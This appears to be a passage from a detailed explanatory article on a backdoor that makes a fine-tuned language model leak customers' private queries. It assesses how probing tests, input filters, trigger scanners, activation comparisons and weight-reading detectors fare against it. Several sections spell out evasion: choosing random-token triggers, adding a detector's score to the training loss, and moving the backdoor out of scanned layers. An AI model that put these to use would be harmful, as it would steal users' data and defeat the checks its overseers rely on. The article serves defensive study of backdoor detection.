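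The paper doesn't explain why the made-up trigger is weaker, but one plausible reason is that a pretrained model can already make some sense of an English request for training data. Even the clean model returned 9.1% of the queries when given the English trigger. With a meaningless string, the model has to learn the whole behaviour from the provider's examples.

Benchmarks would not reveal the made-up trigger either. The backdoored model scored 71.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.3% for the clean model, and 32.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.0%.

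### Why asking stops working

A useful language model responds in roughly the same way to different wordings of a request. When the provider trains the model to answer an English request for training data, the model therefore also becomes more likely to answer paraphrases of that request. In this experiment, the paraphrase recovered about two-thirds as many queries as the trigger.

If the trigger is a made-up string, no sentence the insurer might think of means the same thing, so the insurer has no reason to expect that asking for the training data will have any effect. The test relies on the backdoor responding to requests that resemble the trigger, and the attacker decides whether any such requests exist. Zhang and colleagues note, when discussing other defences, that the adversary can choose the trigger arbitrarily and the developer has no access to it.

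An attacker has reason to avoid an English trigger even if nobody tests for backdoors. With one, any visitor who asks the insurer's chatbot for its training data might receive customers' questions. That visitor might report the problem, or a competitor might collect the data before the attacker does. If the trigger is a made-up string, only someone who knows it can get most of the stolen data.

The provider can also test the backdoored model before release. It has the clean model, which the developer lacks, so it can fine-tune both versions on public data and probe them with any number of English requests. If a request produces a suspicious score, the provider can change the trigger or the training examples and try again. The developer gets only one model and has to judge it without knowing what the provider has already tested.

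Asking in more than one way would still improve the test against a careless attacker. Zhang and colleagues used a single paraphrase, and another might have recovered more or less than 26.7%. With only one wording, the insurer could happen to pick a bad one and miss even an English trigger. Trying twenty wordings would reduce that risk, but it would help much less against a made-up string, because the backdoor wouldn't respond to any of them.

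### Could the developer guess the string?

Instead of asking in English, the developer could try strings until one triggers the backdoor. Success would be easy to recognise, since a long private query repeated word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, there are too many possible strings to try them all.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A trigger of *k* tokens can then take this many forms:

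number of possible triggers = 50,000^*k*

Suppose also that the developer can generate 1,000 short outputs per second and collects ten for each candidate, so it can test 100 candidates per second.

| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | About 8 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | About 290 days |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 billion billion | About 2 billion years |

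On average, the developer would find the trigger halfway through the search. With a thousand times as much computing power, the developer could try all the two-token triggers in about seven hours, but the four-token triggers would still take about 2 million years. Each extra token multiplies the developer's work by 50,000 and adds almost no work for the attacker, who only has to store a slightly longer string. Many models have vocabularies larger than 50,000 tokens, so searching them would take even longer.

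This calculation assumes that every string is equally likely. If the attacker picks a name, a date or a favourite phrase, the search becomes much easier because the developer can try likely strings first. The attacker can avoid this by having a computer pick the tokens at random.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong guess gives no hint about how close it was. If the model leaked slightly more whenever one token was right, the developer could find a four-token trigger one token at a time, in at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 guesses, or about half an hour at the same speed. Zhang and colleagues did not test near misses, such as the made-up string with one part changed, so nobody knows whether their backdoor gives this kind of partial response. Scanners that search for triggers look for similar hints in the model's weights as well as its outputs.

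### Is 6.2% different from 4.6%?

In response to the paraphrase, the backdoored model with the made-up trigger revealed 6.2% of the queries, about a third more than the clean model's 4.6%. "Comparable" may therefore understate the difference, and a careful developer might still be able to detect it.

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary by chance. For the difference between two proportions, each measured on *n* queries, it is:

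SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.062, p₂ = 0.046 and n = 5,000:

SE = √( 0.062 × 0.938/5,000 + 0.046 × 0.954/5,000 ) ≈ 0.0045

The difference is 1.6 percentage points and the standard error is about 0.45 points, so the two models differ by about 3.5 standard errors. By convention, a difference of more than two standard errors counts as statistically significant. If the two models had the same leak rate, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 2,500 experiments.

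The formula assumes that the model leaks each query independently of the others. This is unlikely here, because the model receives one request for all the queries that share an opening word, and if it handles that request badly, it may miss many of them together. In Dolly, 50 opening words begin 88.5% of the queries, an average of about 88 queries per word.

Statisticians correct for such groups by multiplying the square of the standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. The correlation is 0 if the queries behave independently and 1 if the model always leaks all of a group or none of it. With m = 88, a correlation of only 0.03 makes the factor about 3.6. The standard error rises to about 0.86 points, so the difference is only 1.9 standard errors. Unequal group sizes raise the standard error further, and opening words vary greatly in frequency.

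Both models trained on the same 5,000 queries, and some queries are probably easy for any model to memorise. Accounting for this would instead reduce the standard error, but a proper calculation requires knowing which queries each model leaked, and Zhang and colleagues published only the totals.

Even a perfect calculation would not settle whether the test works. It could show that these two models leak at different rates, but the developer wants to know whether a clean model could have produced the suspect's score. The clean model's own results show how different those questions are. Here is the simple formula applied to three pairs of scores from the same study:

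| Scores compared | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: made-up-trigger model (6.2%) and clean model (4.6%) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Clean model: English trigger (9.1%) and paraphrase (4.6%) | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Clean model, English trigger: two published figures (9.1% and 5.0%) | 4.1 | 8.0 |

Changing the wording moved the clean model's score by 4.5 points, almost three times the gap between the clean and backdoored models. A general rule such as "reject any model that leaks more than 6%" would therefore not work, because the clean model would fail with one wording and pass with another. Comparisons that keep the wording fixed could still work.

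The four-point gap between the two published scores for the same clean model is harder to explain. A different number of outputs could account for it, but the backdoored model scored exactly 39.6% in both tables. If repeating the measurement can move a clean score that much, a difference of 1.6 points means very little. If the true score with the English trigger is 5.0%, changing the wording had hardly any effect.

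### How much do clean models differ?

To judge the suspect's 6.2%, the developer needs to know how much clean models' scores vary on the same test. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve centred on 4.6%. If the standard deviation is half a point, fewer than one clean model in 1,000 would reach 6.2%, and the developer could reject the suspect with confidence. About one in 18 would reach it if the standard deviation is one point, and more than one in five if it is two points. Zhang and colleagues measured only one clean model with the paraphrase, so the standard deviation could be any of these.

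The result for the English trigger is much less sensitive to this, because ordinary variation would have to be very large to explain it. The score of 26.7% is 22 points above the clean model's and almost three times the higher of the clean model's two published scores with that trigger.

Zhang and colleagues measured the match ratio on four clean models, which gives a rougher picture of how clean models vary. With the English trigger, the mean match ratios on Dolly ranged from 11.6% for the smallest Llama to 18.7% for the largest Qwen. Suppose the insurer uses the paraphrase to test the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose backdoor has an English trigger. The mean is 17.6%, so the model might look normal if the insurer compared it with the largest clean Qwen. The comparison is inexact because the wordings differ, but changing the wording lowered the 7-billion-parameter clean model's ratio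 by only about two points. On this measure, even the easy case depends on having a closely matched clean model.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) make a wider comparison in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned four instruction-following models using 5,040 examples from each of two datasets, OpenMathInstruct (mathematics problems) and AceReason (mathematics and programming problems). They also built their own version of Zhang and colleagues' attack and fine-tuned the backdoored models on the same data. They counted a query as leaked if an output reproduced it almost word for word, allowing small changes such as a different verb tense. The table gives the percentage of queries leaked.

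| Model | OpenMathInstruct, clean | OpenMathInstruct, backdoored | AceReason, clean | AceReason, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1.84 | 3.89 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2.31 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 2.21 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 1.85 | 2.22 | 1.21 | 4.52 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 2.38 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 0.22 |

Among the clean models, the leakiest leaked about 30% more than the least leaky on OpenMathInstruct and about 60% more on AceReason. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model with the made-up trigger leaked about 35% more than the clean one. Differences of that size can therefore occur between clean models. The comparison is loose because the data, the requests and the definition of a leak differ, and the rates are much lower.

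The clean model leaked more than the backdoored one in four of the eight pairs, so a developer who rejected whichever model leaked more would have rejected the clean one in those pairs. With Llama on OpenMathInstruct, the clean model leaked more than four times as much as the backdoored one.

These results need some caution. Furukawa and Oprea were presenting their own attack and included Zhang and colleagues' for comparison, so their re-implementation may be less carefully tuned than the original. The backdoor may also be less effective on specialised problems than on general requests. Where the backdoored model leaked only 0.22% of the queries, the attack hardly worked, so missing it would have done the insurer little harm. The results are stronger evidence that clean models vary than that working backdoors are hard to detect.

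A developer could measure the false alarm rate directly by running the test on many clean models, but this would take a lot of work. If *k* clean models all pass, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*k*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With twenty passes, it could still be about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 models, each fine-tuned on the same data and known to be clean. No insurer would do this to choose a chatbot, but a research institute could do it with public datasets, although its results might not carry over to the insurer's data.

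The missed detection rate is just as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested one base model, one dataset, one paraphrase and one made-up string, and they report no repeated training runs. Their one working example is enough to show that an attacker can evade the test, but not how often evasion succeeds or whether the 1.6-point gap would grow on a larger model that memorises more.

### What the developer can do with the score

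Passing the test rules out little more than a careless attacker. Suppose that one model in 1,000 contains this backdoor, that half of the attackers use an English trigger, and that the test catches every English trigger and no others. After a pass, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. But an attacker who has read about the test has little reason to use English, and if every attacker uses a made-up string instead, a pass leaves the chance at one in 1,000.

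Even a low score can indicate a privacy problem unrelated to the backdoor. The clean model output about 230 complete queries in response to a request in ordinary English. If those queries contained customers' medical details, the insurer would have a confidentiality problem without any attacker having tampered with the model. The test is useful for measuring this ordinary leakage, even if it misses backdoors.

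A high score is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it does not prove that the provider is responsible. Furukawa and Oprea showed that a user can cause a similar leak by contributing to the fine-tuning data. They added 100 malicious examples to the 5,040 legitimate ones and fine-tuned a clean 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. Requests for questions on particular topics then recovered 8.44% of the other OpenMathInstruct queries almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without the malicious examples. An insurer that fine-tunes on conversations collected from the public could therefore start with a clean model and still get a high score. It would need to inspect those conversations before blaming the provider or replacing the model, because fine-tuning a new model on the same data could bring the leak back.

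## Would other backdoor detectors catch it?

The probing test consists of requests in ordinary words, so it misses a made-up trigger. Most other backdoor detectors work without asking for training data. Some check each message before the model answers, while others search for the trigger or compare the model's internal activity with another model's. Researchers built these detectors for backdoors that make a model mislabel text, insult people or help with crimes, so they may not work on a backdoor that makes it reveal a customer's question from the fine-tuning data.

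Zhang and colleagues think other detectors would not catch their backdoor. They reviewed the defences in a 2024 survey of backdoor research and concluded that all were either infeasible or ineffective against their attack. They had tested one of these defences, further fine-tuning, and found that it tended to increase the leak. But they rejected the detectors based on how those detectors work, without running them.

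### Filtering odd words

ONION is a filter that deletes suspicious words from a message before the main model reads it. Qi and colleagues published it in 2021 as a defence against text backdoors whose trigger is a word or sentence inserted into otherwise normal text. It uses a small separate language model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of the message, which is low for fluent text and high for strange text:

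perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

ONION then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity again:

suspicion score of a word = perplexity of the message − perplexity without that word

If the score is above a threshold, the filter deletes the word. Suppose "Does mould vq count?" has a perplexity of 900 and "Does mould count?" has a perplexity of 150. The score for "vq" is 750, so the filter removes it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that ONION cut the success of five attacks on text classifiers by more than 40% on average, while lowering accuracy on clean text by only about 1%.

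STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, checks whether a classifier's prediction is suspiciously stable. It alters an input many times and records the predicted class each time. The prediction for a normal input usually changes once enough of the input is altered, but a trigger can force the same class every time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these filters work only when a trigger is hidden inside an ordinary input. In their attack, the secret instruction is the whole message, and the provider leaves the ordinary training examples unchanged. The model therefore behaves normally on ordinary messages, and the filters have nothing to detect in them.

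The objection is convincing for STRIP, which only works if there is a fixed set of classes and the payload stays the same when the rest of the input changes. In this attack, the stolen text changes with the opening word, and even identical requests can return different queries.

The objection is weaker for ONION, because GPT-2 can measure the perplexity of any message, even one that is only a trigger. An English trigger would pass because it is fluent, but the made-up string that gets past the probing test would have a very high perplexity. ONION might still miss that string, because deleting one strange token leaves all the others, so the message stays almost as strange. The insurer could instead check the perplexity of the whole message.

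Probing and perplexity checks could each catch some triggers that the other misses. The probing test exposed the English trigger, and a perplexity check would probably expose the made-up one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two together. A fluent trigger on an unrelated subject might get past both.

The insurer would also have to deal with false alarms. Customers misspell words, paste in claim numbers and write in other languages, all of which raise perplexity. If the website receives 10,000 messages a day and the filter flags 1% of them, staff could review all 100, but blocking them automatically would leave many real customers without an answer.

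### Looking for repeated requests

The insurer can also find the attack by counting identical messages. If the attacker collected 2,000 outputs for each of 50 opening words, as Zhang and colleagues did, the insurer would see 50 different messages, each logged 2,000 times.

An attacker could use many accounts and spread the messages over a year, sending about 274 a day. That is 2.7% of the traffic on a site that receives 10,000 messages a day, and each of the 50 distinct messages would still appear five or six times daily. Real customers often send "Hello", but they don't repeatedly send the same meaningless string followed by a single word.

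Someone has to look at the logs, though, and by then the attacker will already have the first stolen queries. An attacker who only wants a sample could ask ten times for each of 50 words, and those 500 messages might look like normal heavy use. Checking for repeated messages is therefore better for limiting how much an attacker steals than for preventing theft.

### Monitoring the model's confidence

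ConfGuard monitors the model's output instead of its input. A model that has learned one fixed payload often gives each successive token in that payload a probability close to 1. ConfGuard raises an alarm at an unusually long run of such tokens. The insurer runs the model, so it can see these probabilities even though visitors can't.

A stolen query could produce a run like this. Most copying errors happen near the start of an output, so the model might assign lower probabilities to the first few tokens of a long query and very high probabilities to the rest.

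However, the insurer has also trained the model on answers approved by its staff, and some of these probably repeat the same sentences. The model may produce a standard paragraph about excess payments just as confidently as a stolen query. The insurer could set the threshold using normal conversations, but nobody can say how well this would separate stolen queries from standard paragraphs, because Zhang and colleagues didn't publish token probabilities for whole stolen queries.

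### Getting the model to write its own trigger

These filters and monitors work only once the chatbot is in use. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that a developer can run before deployment, without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance.

The scanner makes the model generate text freely, because a model that has memorised examples from its backdoor training may repeat parts of them, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether any strings from this text cause changes typical of triggers in the output probabilities and in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

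The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked how often a backdoored model reveals anything useful about its backdoor when it generates text freely. Their model had learned to respond to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter by quoting the villain, Voldemort. Only one of the 512 short texts it generated was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it.

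About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. At that rate, about 26 of the generated texts would have contained it too. But Haselhorst and colleagues used plain sampling and left out the scanner's later steps, so they did not test the full scanner. The trigger was also an attitude that can be expressed in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise.

The data-stealing backdoor does have a fixed string. Zhang and colleagues computed the training loss on the whole example, so the model learned to write the secret instruction as well as respond to it. The instruction also appeared in thousands of examples. If given only the marker that opens the user's turn, the released model might well output the instruction, although Zhang and colleagues didn't report trying this. The insurer should run this test before fine-tuning, which may weaken the model's memorization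 of the instruction. A provider could prevent this leak by computing the loss only on the replies.

The scanner's later steps may work less well on this backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase placed in front of every prompt. Here the secret instruction is sent on its own, and the model's replies to it vary, so the usual changes in probabilities and attention might not appear. The insurer could instead fine-tune the model, send it each suspicious string and count how many private queries it returns.

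### Trying thousands of candidates

If free generation reveals nothing, the developer can try strings at random. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test ways of recovering triggers. Depending on the backdoor, the models obeyed harmful requests, labelled harmful messages as safe, gave very negative answers or spoke badly of a particular person. The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have training data or a clean version of the model.

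For each test, Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the real trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

They also tried gradient-based search, which uses the model's weights to work out what changes to a string would make a chosen behaviour more likely, makes those changes, and repeats. It never found the trigger but did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor.

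The list did better, but Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on it themselves and inserted every candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger to work. Their result shows that a developer who tries the right string can often recognise it, but not that the developer would find it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a particular token about 19% of the time.

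The cost of scoring one list is:

24,000 candidates × 150 prompts = 3.6 million outputs

At 1,000 outputs per second, this takes an hour. Trying all 128,000 tokens would take a little over five hours, so a developer could rule out single-token triggers for a model of this size. A random string of four tokens would take too long to find this way, as calculated earlier.

Triggers with a meaning are easier to come across because related text can also set off the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various descriptions of Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. In the probing test, a paraphrase of the English trigger similarly set off the backdoor.

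False hits were a serious problem. The median random token made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model obey 53% of harmful requests. On one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful messages as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from a random token. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false hits by measuring how strongly each string suppressed the internal signal for a behaviour such as refusing. Before using this method to detect backdoors that steal fine-tuning data, a developer would need to identify a similar signal for repeating private queries.

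The insurer can score candidates better by comparing the outputs with its private queries, which a jailbreak is unlikely to reproduce. It could combine each of the 24,000 candidates with each of 50 opening words and collect ten outputs per combination. Generating these 12 million outputs would take about three hours and 20 minutes at the same speed. Any candidate that returned many complete queries would be worth investigating.

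Even this score could produce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Nasr and colleagues used unusual prompts to make ordinary chatbots reveal pretraining data. A clean model might likewise repeat fine-tuning data when given an odd string. The insurer would need to run the same candidates on a clean model to measure how often this happens.

### Feeding the model its own answers

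Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs neither a list of candidates nor the weights. The developer starts with an ordinary message, such as a question about making coffee, then repeatedly sends the model's latest answer back as the message in a new conversation. The text is meant to drift from the starting message towards the fine-tuning data, where it may run into the trigger.

The method was tested on six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each with a planted backdoor. Each model was given 20 chains of up to ten steps. The method exposed the backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains, and did so at least once in five of the six models. Sending the same message ten times instead exposed the backdoor for only one of the 120 starting points.

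Hasan and Hossain also ran the chains on the clean versions of the models and got two false alarms. They report a precision of 92%, meaning that 23 of the 25 alarms were correct. But a developer who rejects a model after a single alarm would reject one or two of the six clean models, depending on whether both false alarms came from the same one. Stopping after four steps removed the false alarms, and the method still caught all five models it had detected. That limit would need to be checked on other models.

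The test models also made drift likely. Backdoor examples made up 80% of their fine-tuning data, and most of these examples involved requests for passwords, keys and other credentials. One of the 20 starting messages was about lost credentials, although Hasan and Hossain say they kept these messages away from the triggers. With a smaller share of backdoor examples, the chains might reach a trigger much less often.

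To expose the data-stealing backdoor, a chain would have to lead the model to write the secret instruction in one of its answers, but the provider's training puts that instruction only in the user's turn. After the insurer's fine-tuning, the chain would be more likely to produce questions and answers about insurance. Some of those might be real customers' questions, which the insurer would recognise, but a clean model could produce them too.

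### Comparing internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a detector that doesn't have to recognise the payload. It uses activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer while processing text. The developer fine-tunes a second model, assumed to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on several thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

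The developer then gives both models a new prompt *x* and measures how far apart their activations are. One version of the score is:

score(*x*) = sum over all layers of ‖ second model's activations − suspect's activations ‖

The bars denote the distance between the two lists of numbers. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the second model did not learn from ordinary text.

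Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, along with models that had other hidden behaviours. In all eight, prompts containing the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. A developer would not have the real triggers, so the researchers also scored 518 groups of more general prompts. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group without setting off the backdoor, so a developer who saw that result would know to investigate that topic.

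In one respect, this is the most promising of these detectors for the data-stealing backdoor, because its score doesn't depend on whether the payload is an insult or a customer's question. But the developer still needs prompts close to the trigger. For an English trigger, the insurer could add a group of requests for training data, which the probing test already covers, but there are no related prompts to add for a made-up string.

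Two of the tested models had a trigger of this kind, a memorised string that unlocked harmful answers. The highest-ranked groups didn't reveal the string, but they contained requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. A data-stealing backdoor might also affect prompts without its trigger, but the probing results give little sign of this. On such prompts, the model with the made-up string behaved almost like a clean one.

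Another difficulty is that the difference in activations could disappear if the second model comes from the same provider and shares the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues compared two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model, which comes from a different provider. The trigger prompts still stood out, but their scores fell from about 10 and 8 standard deviations above normal to about 3 and 4. For one of them, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included any related to the trigger.

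A high rank doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked the ordinary released version of a Qwen model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. They attribute this to the model's later training and say their method can't show whether anyone intended it. Every model has a highest-ranked group, so a person has to decide whether that group's rank means anything.

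### A payload that changes with the data

Several detectors with very good published results depend on a fixed payload. BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger. According to Hasan and Hossain, it starts with each token in the vocabulary and repeatedly adds the token most likely to follow across a range of harmless prompts. If the model has learned a fixed harmful sentence, the words in that sentence strongly predict each other even without the trigger. On 153 models, BAIT averaged a score of 0.98, where 1 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing.

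ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a second trigger. A model that already has a backdoor picks up the new trigger more easily than a clean one. Hasan and Hossain report near-perfect results with 10 to 20 messages per model, but they say that the developer must know what type of payload to expect and that ICLScan can't detect backdoors whose harmful output changes.

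The data-stealing backdoor has no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct, because its output depends on the requested opening word and the developer's fine-tuning data.

The other detectors differ in how much they depend on the payload:

| Detector | What the backdoors in the tests did | What the developer has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate search, Hughes and colleagues | Obeyed harmful requests, mislabelled messages or gave negative answers | A type of behaviour chosen in advance |
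| Output-to-input loops, Hasan and Hossain | Printed the name of one of eleven kinds of attack | Words from a fixed list |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | Quoted Voldemort, made sexist remarks or gave harmful help, among others | Prompts that the suspect processes unusually |

A changing payload is a bigger problem for someone who scans a model before the developer fine-tunes it. At that stage, the secret instruction makes the model repeat queries from the provider's training data. Someone without this data would see only a harmless question, such as a request for a list of films. It's odd for a model to answer with a question, but the output wouldn't match any list of dangerous outputs.

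After fine-tuning, the insurer can recognise the payload because it has the private queries. In principle, it could then use candidate search and output-to-input loops if it replaced their usual scoring with a comparison against its own data. It would still have to find the trigger, which the new scoring doesn't help with.

None of the three 2026 studies in the table tested a data-stealing backdoor. The largest category in Hasan and Hossain's training data is called "data exfiltration", but those backdoors only print that label when someone asks for credentials and don't repeat anything from a later fine-tuning dataset. To test a detector on the real attack, researchers would have to fine-tune each suspect model on known data, run the detector and check whether the strings it flags make the model return that data.

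## What happens to detectors when the attacker knows how they work?

Researchers usually test a detector on backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade it. But a provider can run a published detector on its own model and keep changing the training until the model passes, as it can with the probing test. A 95% detection rate on older backdoors is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch this provider's backdoor.

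Most detectors measure a side effect of the backdoor, such as odd attention patterns or unusually confident output, because the developer doesn't know the trigger. The made-up trigger removed nearly all of the side effect that the probing test measures but left most of the theft intact.

An attacker who knows how a detector calculates its score can include the score in what the training minimises:

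attacker's loss = loss on ordinary and backdoor examples + λ × detector's score

λ sets how strongly the attacker's training pushes down the detector's score. If a model can have the backdoor without the side effect the detector measures, the attacker may be able to evade the detector without weakening the backdoor. Otherwise, raising λ weakens the backdoor too. We can't tell which is true from tests on older backdoors, because they were all trained with λ set to zero.

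### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector and a series of attempts to defeat it. The detector reads only the suspect model's weights, whereas *The Trigger in the Haystack* and *ToxScreen* search for triggers by running the model.

It relies on the idea that a model trained to watch for a particular token will process that token differently in its early layers. The developer subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect, which gives a table of changes, ΔW, for each part of each layer. For every token in the vocabulary, the developer then calculates how strongly these changes act on it:

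salience of a token = ‖ΔW · x‖

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the bars denote the length of the result. Salience alone is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean models, their saliences had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own normal range in clean models:

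z = (salience in the suspect − mean salience in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is only 0.5. Another token has a salience of 5.0, but clean models average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z is 6. The second token is much more suspicious despite its lower salience. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and selects the token with the highest value, skipping punctuation and very short fragments.

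Khilar tested this on small models that answered questions about capital cities. The models normally gave the correct capital even if the user suggested a wrong one, but a short phrase at the start of the message made them agree with the user. In all 14 models, the method identified one of the trigger's tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating any of the six triggers used in these models, so the formula wasn't tuned to fit them.

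Even one token can be useful. In an earlier set of six models, deleting the named token from every message cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

The insurer would find the method harder to use because it requires at least five clean models fine-tuned from the same base as the suspect, plus a trusted model for comparison. If a stranger has uploaded an altered copy of a well-known open model, the original is public, and the insurer could fine-tune it several times to make the clean models. If the provider trained the model from scratch and released only the final version, the insurer has no trustworthy model to subtract.

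Made-up triggers are another problem for the method. It skips tokens that contain digits or punctuation, so it can't name a trigger made only of these. It also names just one token, and the developer has to guess the rest, which may be easy with an English phrase. But if the trigger is four random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, knowing one of them but not its position leaves 4 × 50,000³ possibilities, which would take about 160,000 years to try at the earlier rate of 100 per second. The other tokens may not rank highly enough to help. In one of Khilar's early experiments, two pieces of a trigger ranked first and second, but another ranked between about 1,700th and 14,000th.

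### What it cost to hide the trigger

Khilar then tried to hide the trigger from the method. The table shows how often the method still identified the trigger, and what the attacker lost by trying to hide it.

| What the attacker did | Trigger named | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 | – |
| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | None in 20 GPT-2 models; one Qwen model lost its backdoor |
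| Filled those layers with changes of normal size instead | 6 of 8 with each of two fillers | None |
| Left more layers unchanged | 4 of 8 | Not reported |
| Left more layers unchanged and filled them | 0 of 16 | None with one filler, damage to 4 of 8 backdoors with the other |
| Added the detector's score to the training loss | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

The method did well against the milder evasions. It scans only the early layers, but when the attacker left the first few unchanged, the trace of the trigger moved to slightly later layers that the method also scans. On one of the two base models, all the misses against these evasions came from the same trigger, so they reflect a single weakness.

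Moving the backdoor out of the scanned layers and filling the gap with other weight changes defeated the method in all 16 models. Khilar is inconsistent about how much this weakened the backdoor. The paper's conclusion says the backdoor is lost about half the time, but that applies only when the filler is copied from a clean model. That filler damaged four of eight backdoors, yet the average success rate across all eight was still 77%, so even the damaged ones must have worked more than half the time on average. When the filler was random changes of the same size, all eight backdoors kept working fully. An attacker would choose random changes, and could therefore evade detection with effectively no damage to the backdoor.

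Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem, because some layers produce high scores even in clean models and obscure the layers that contain the trigger. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each layer's scores by that layer's highest score in a clean model. With that correction, the method identified the trigger in only three of eight ordinary backdoored models, down from all eight.

Earlier versions of the method used more elaborate rules for choosing which layers to read. One version skipped the layers the attacker had left unchanged and read the first ones that had changed. Retraining the unchanged layers on clean data made it read the wrong layers, and it failed on all ten models. Khilar concludes that a suspect model's weights should have as little influence as possible on where a detector looks, because the attacker controls those weights.

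The last attack in the table follows the formula at the start of this section. The attacker penalised the trigger's salience during training, and the method no longer identified the trigger in either design, at any strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions stayed at 88%. Each combination of trigger and strength had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

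The penalty left the trigger in the weights. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, but a different token had the highest score overall. Khilar suggests that a list of ten candidates, one from each point, would have included the trigger in every case. For one of the two triggers, however, the point Khilar identifies is in a layer the standard method doesn't scan. Nobody has measured how many false alarms such a list would cause, and an attacker could penalise each point separately.

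The models in these experiments were very different from the insurer's chatbot. They had at most 500 million parameters, and all learned the same artificial task with the same payload. The smallest model Zhang and colleagues used is six times as large as the largest of these. According to Khilar's review of related work, another detector that reads weights separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

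### A trace the backdoor doesn't need

Khilar tested whether the weights that reveal the trigger also make it work by restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model. The backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. It disappeared only when Khilar reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers entirely, depending on the model, which suggests the model recognises the trigger in several overlapping ways.

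The trace can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, retraining on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first, so the detector would flag a model that was no longer harmful.

So the method tracks something that usually accompanies a trigger but doesn't make it work. This helps explain why the attacker could suppress the trace without losing anything. The model had other ways to recognise the phrase, and training only had to favour those. According to Khilar's review, attackers have also evaded detectors that monitor activations, though doing so can make a model worse at its task.

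### Detectors that held up

Some detectors have done much better in adaptive tests. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AMDET, a detector for vision-language models, which match text with images. It relies on the paper's observation that a trigger draws almost all of the model's attention, making its internal representations of all the words in a sentence nearly identical. AMDET searches for an artificial input that has this effect. It then checks how far that input changes the model's output, and whether small changes to the input affect the result smoothly, which helps separate planted backdoors from quirks of clean models.

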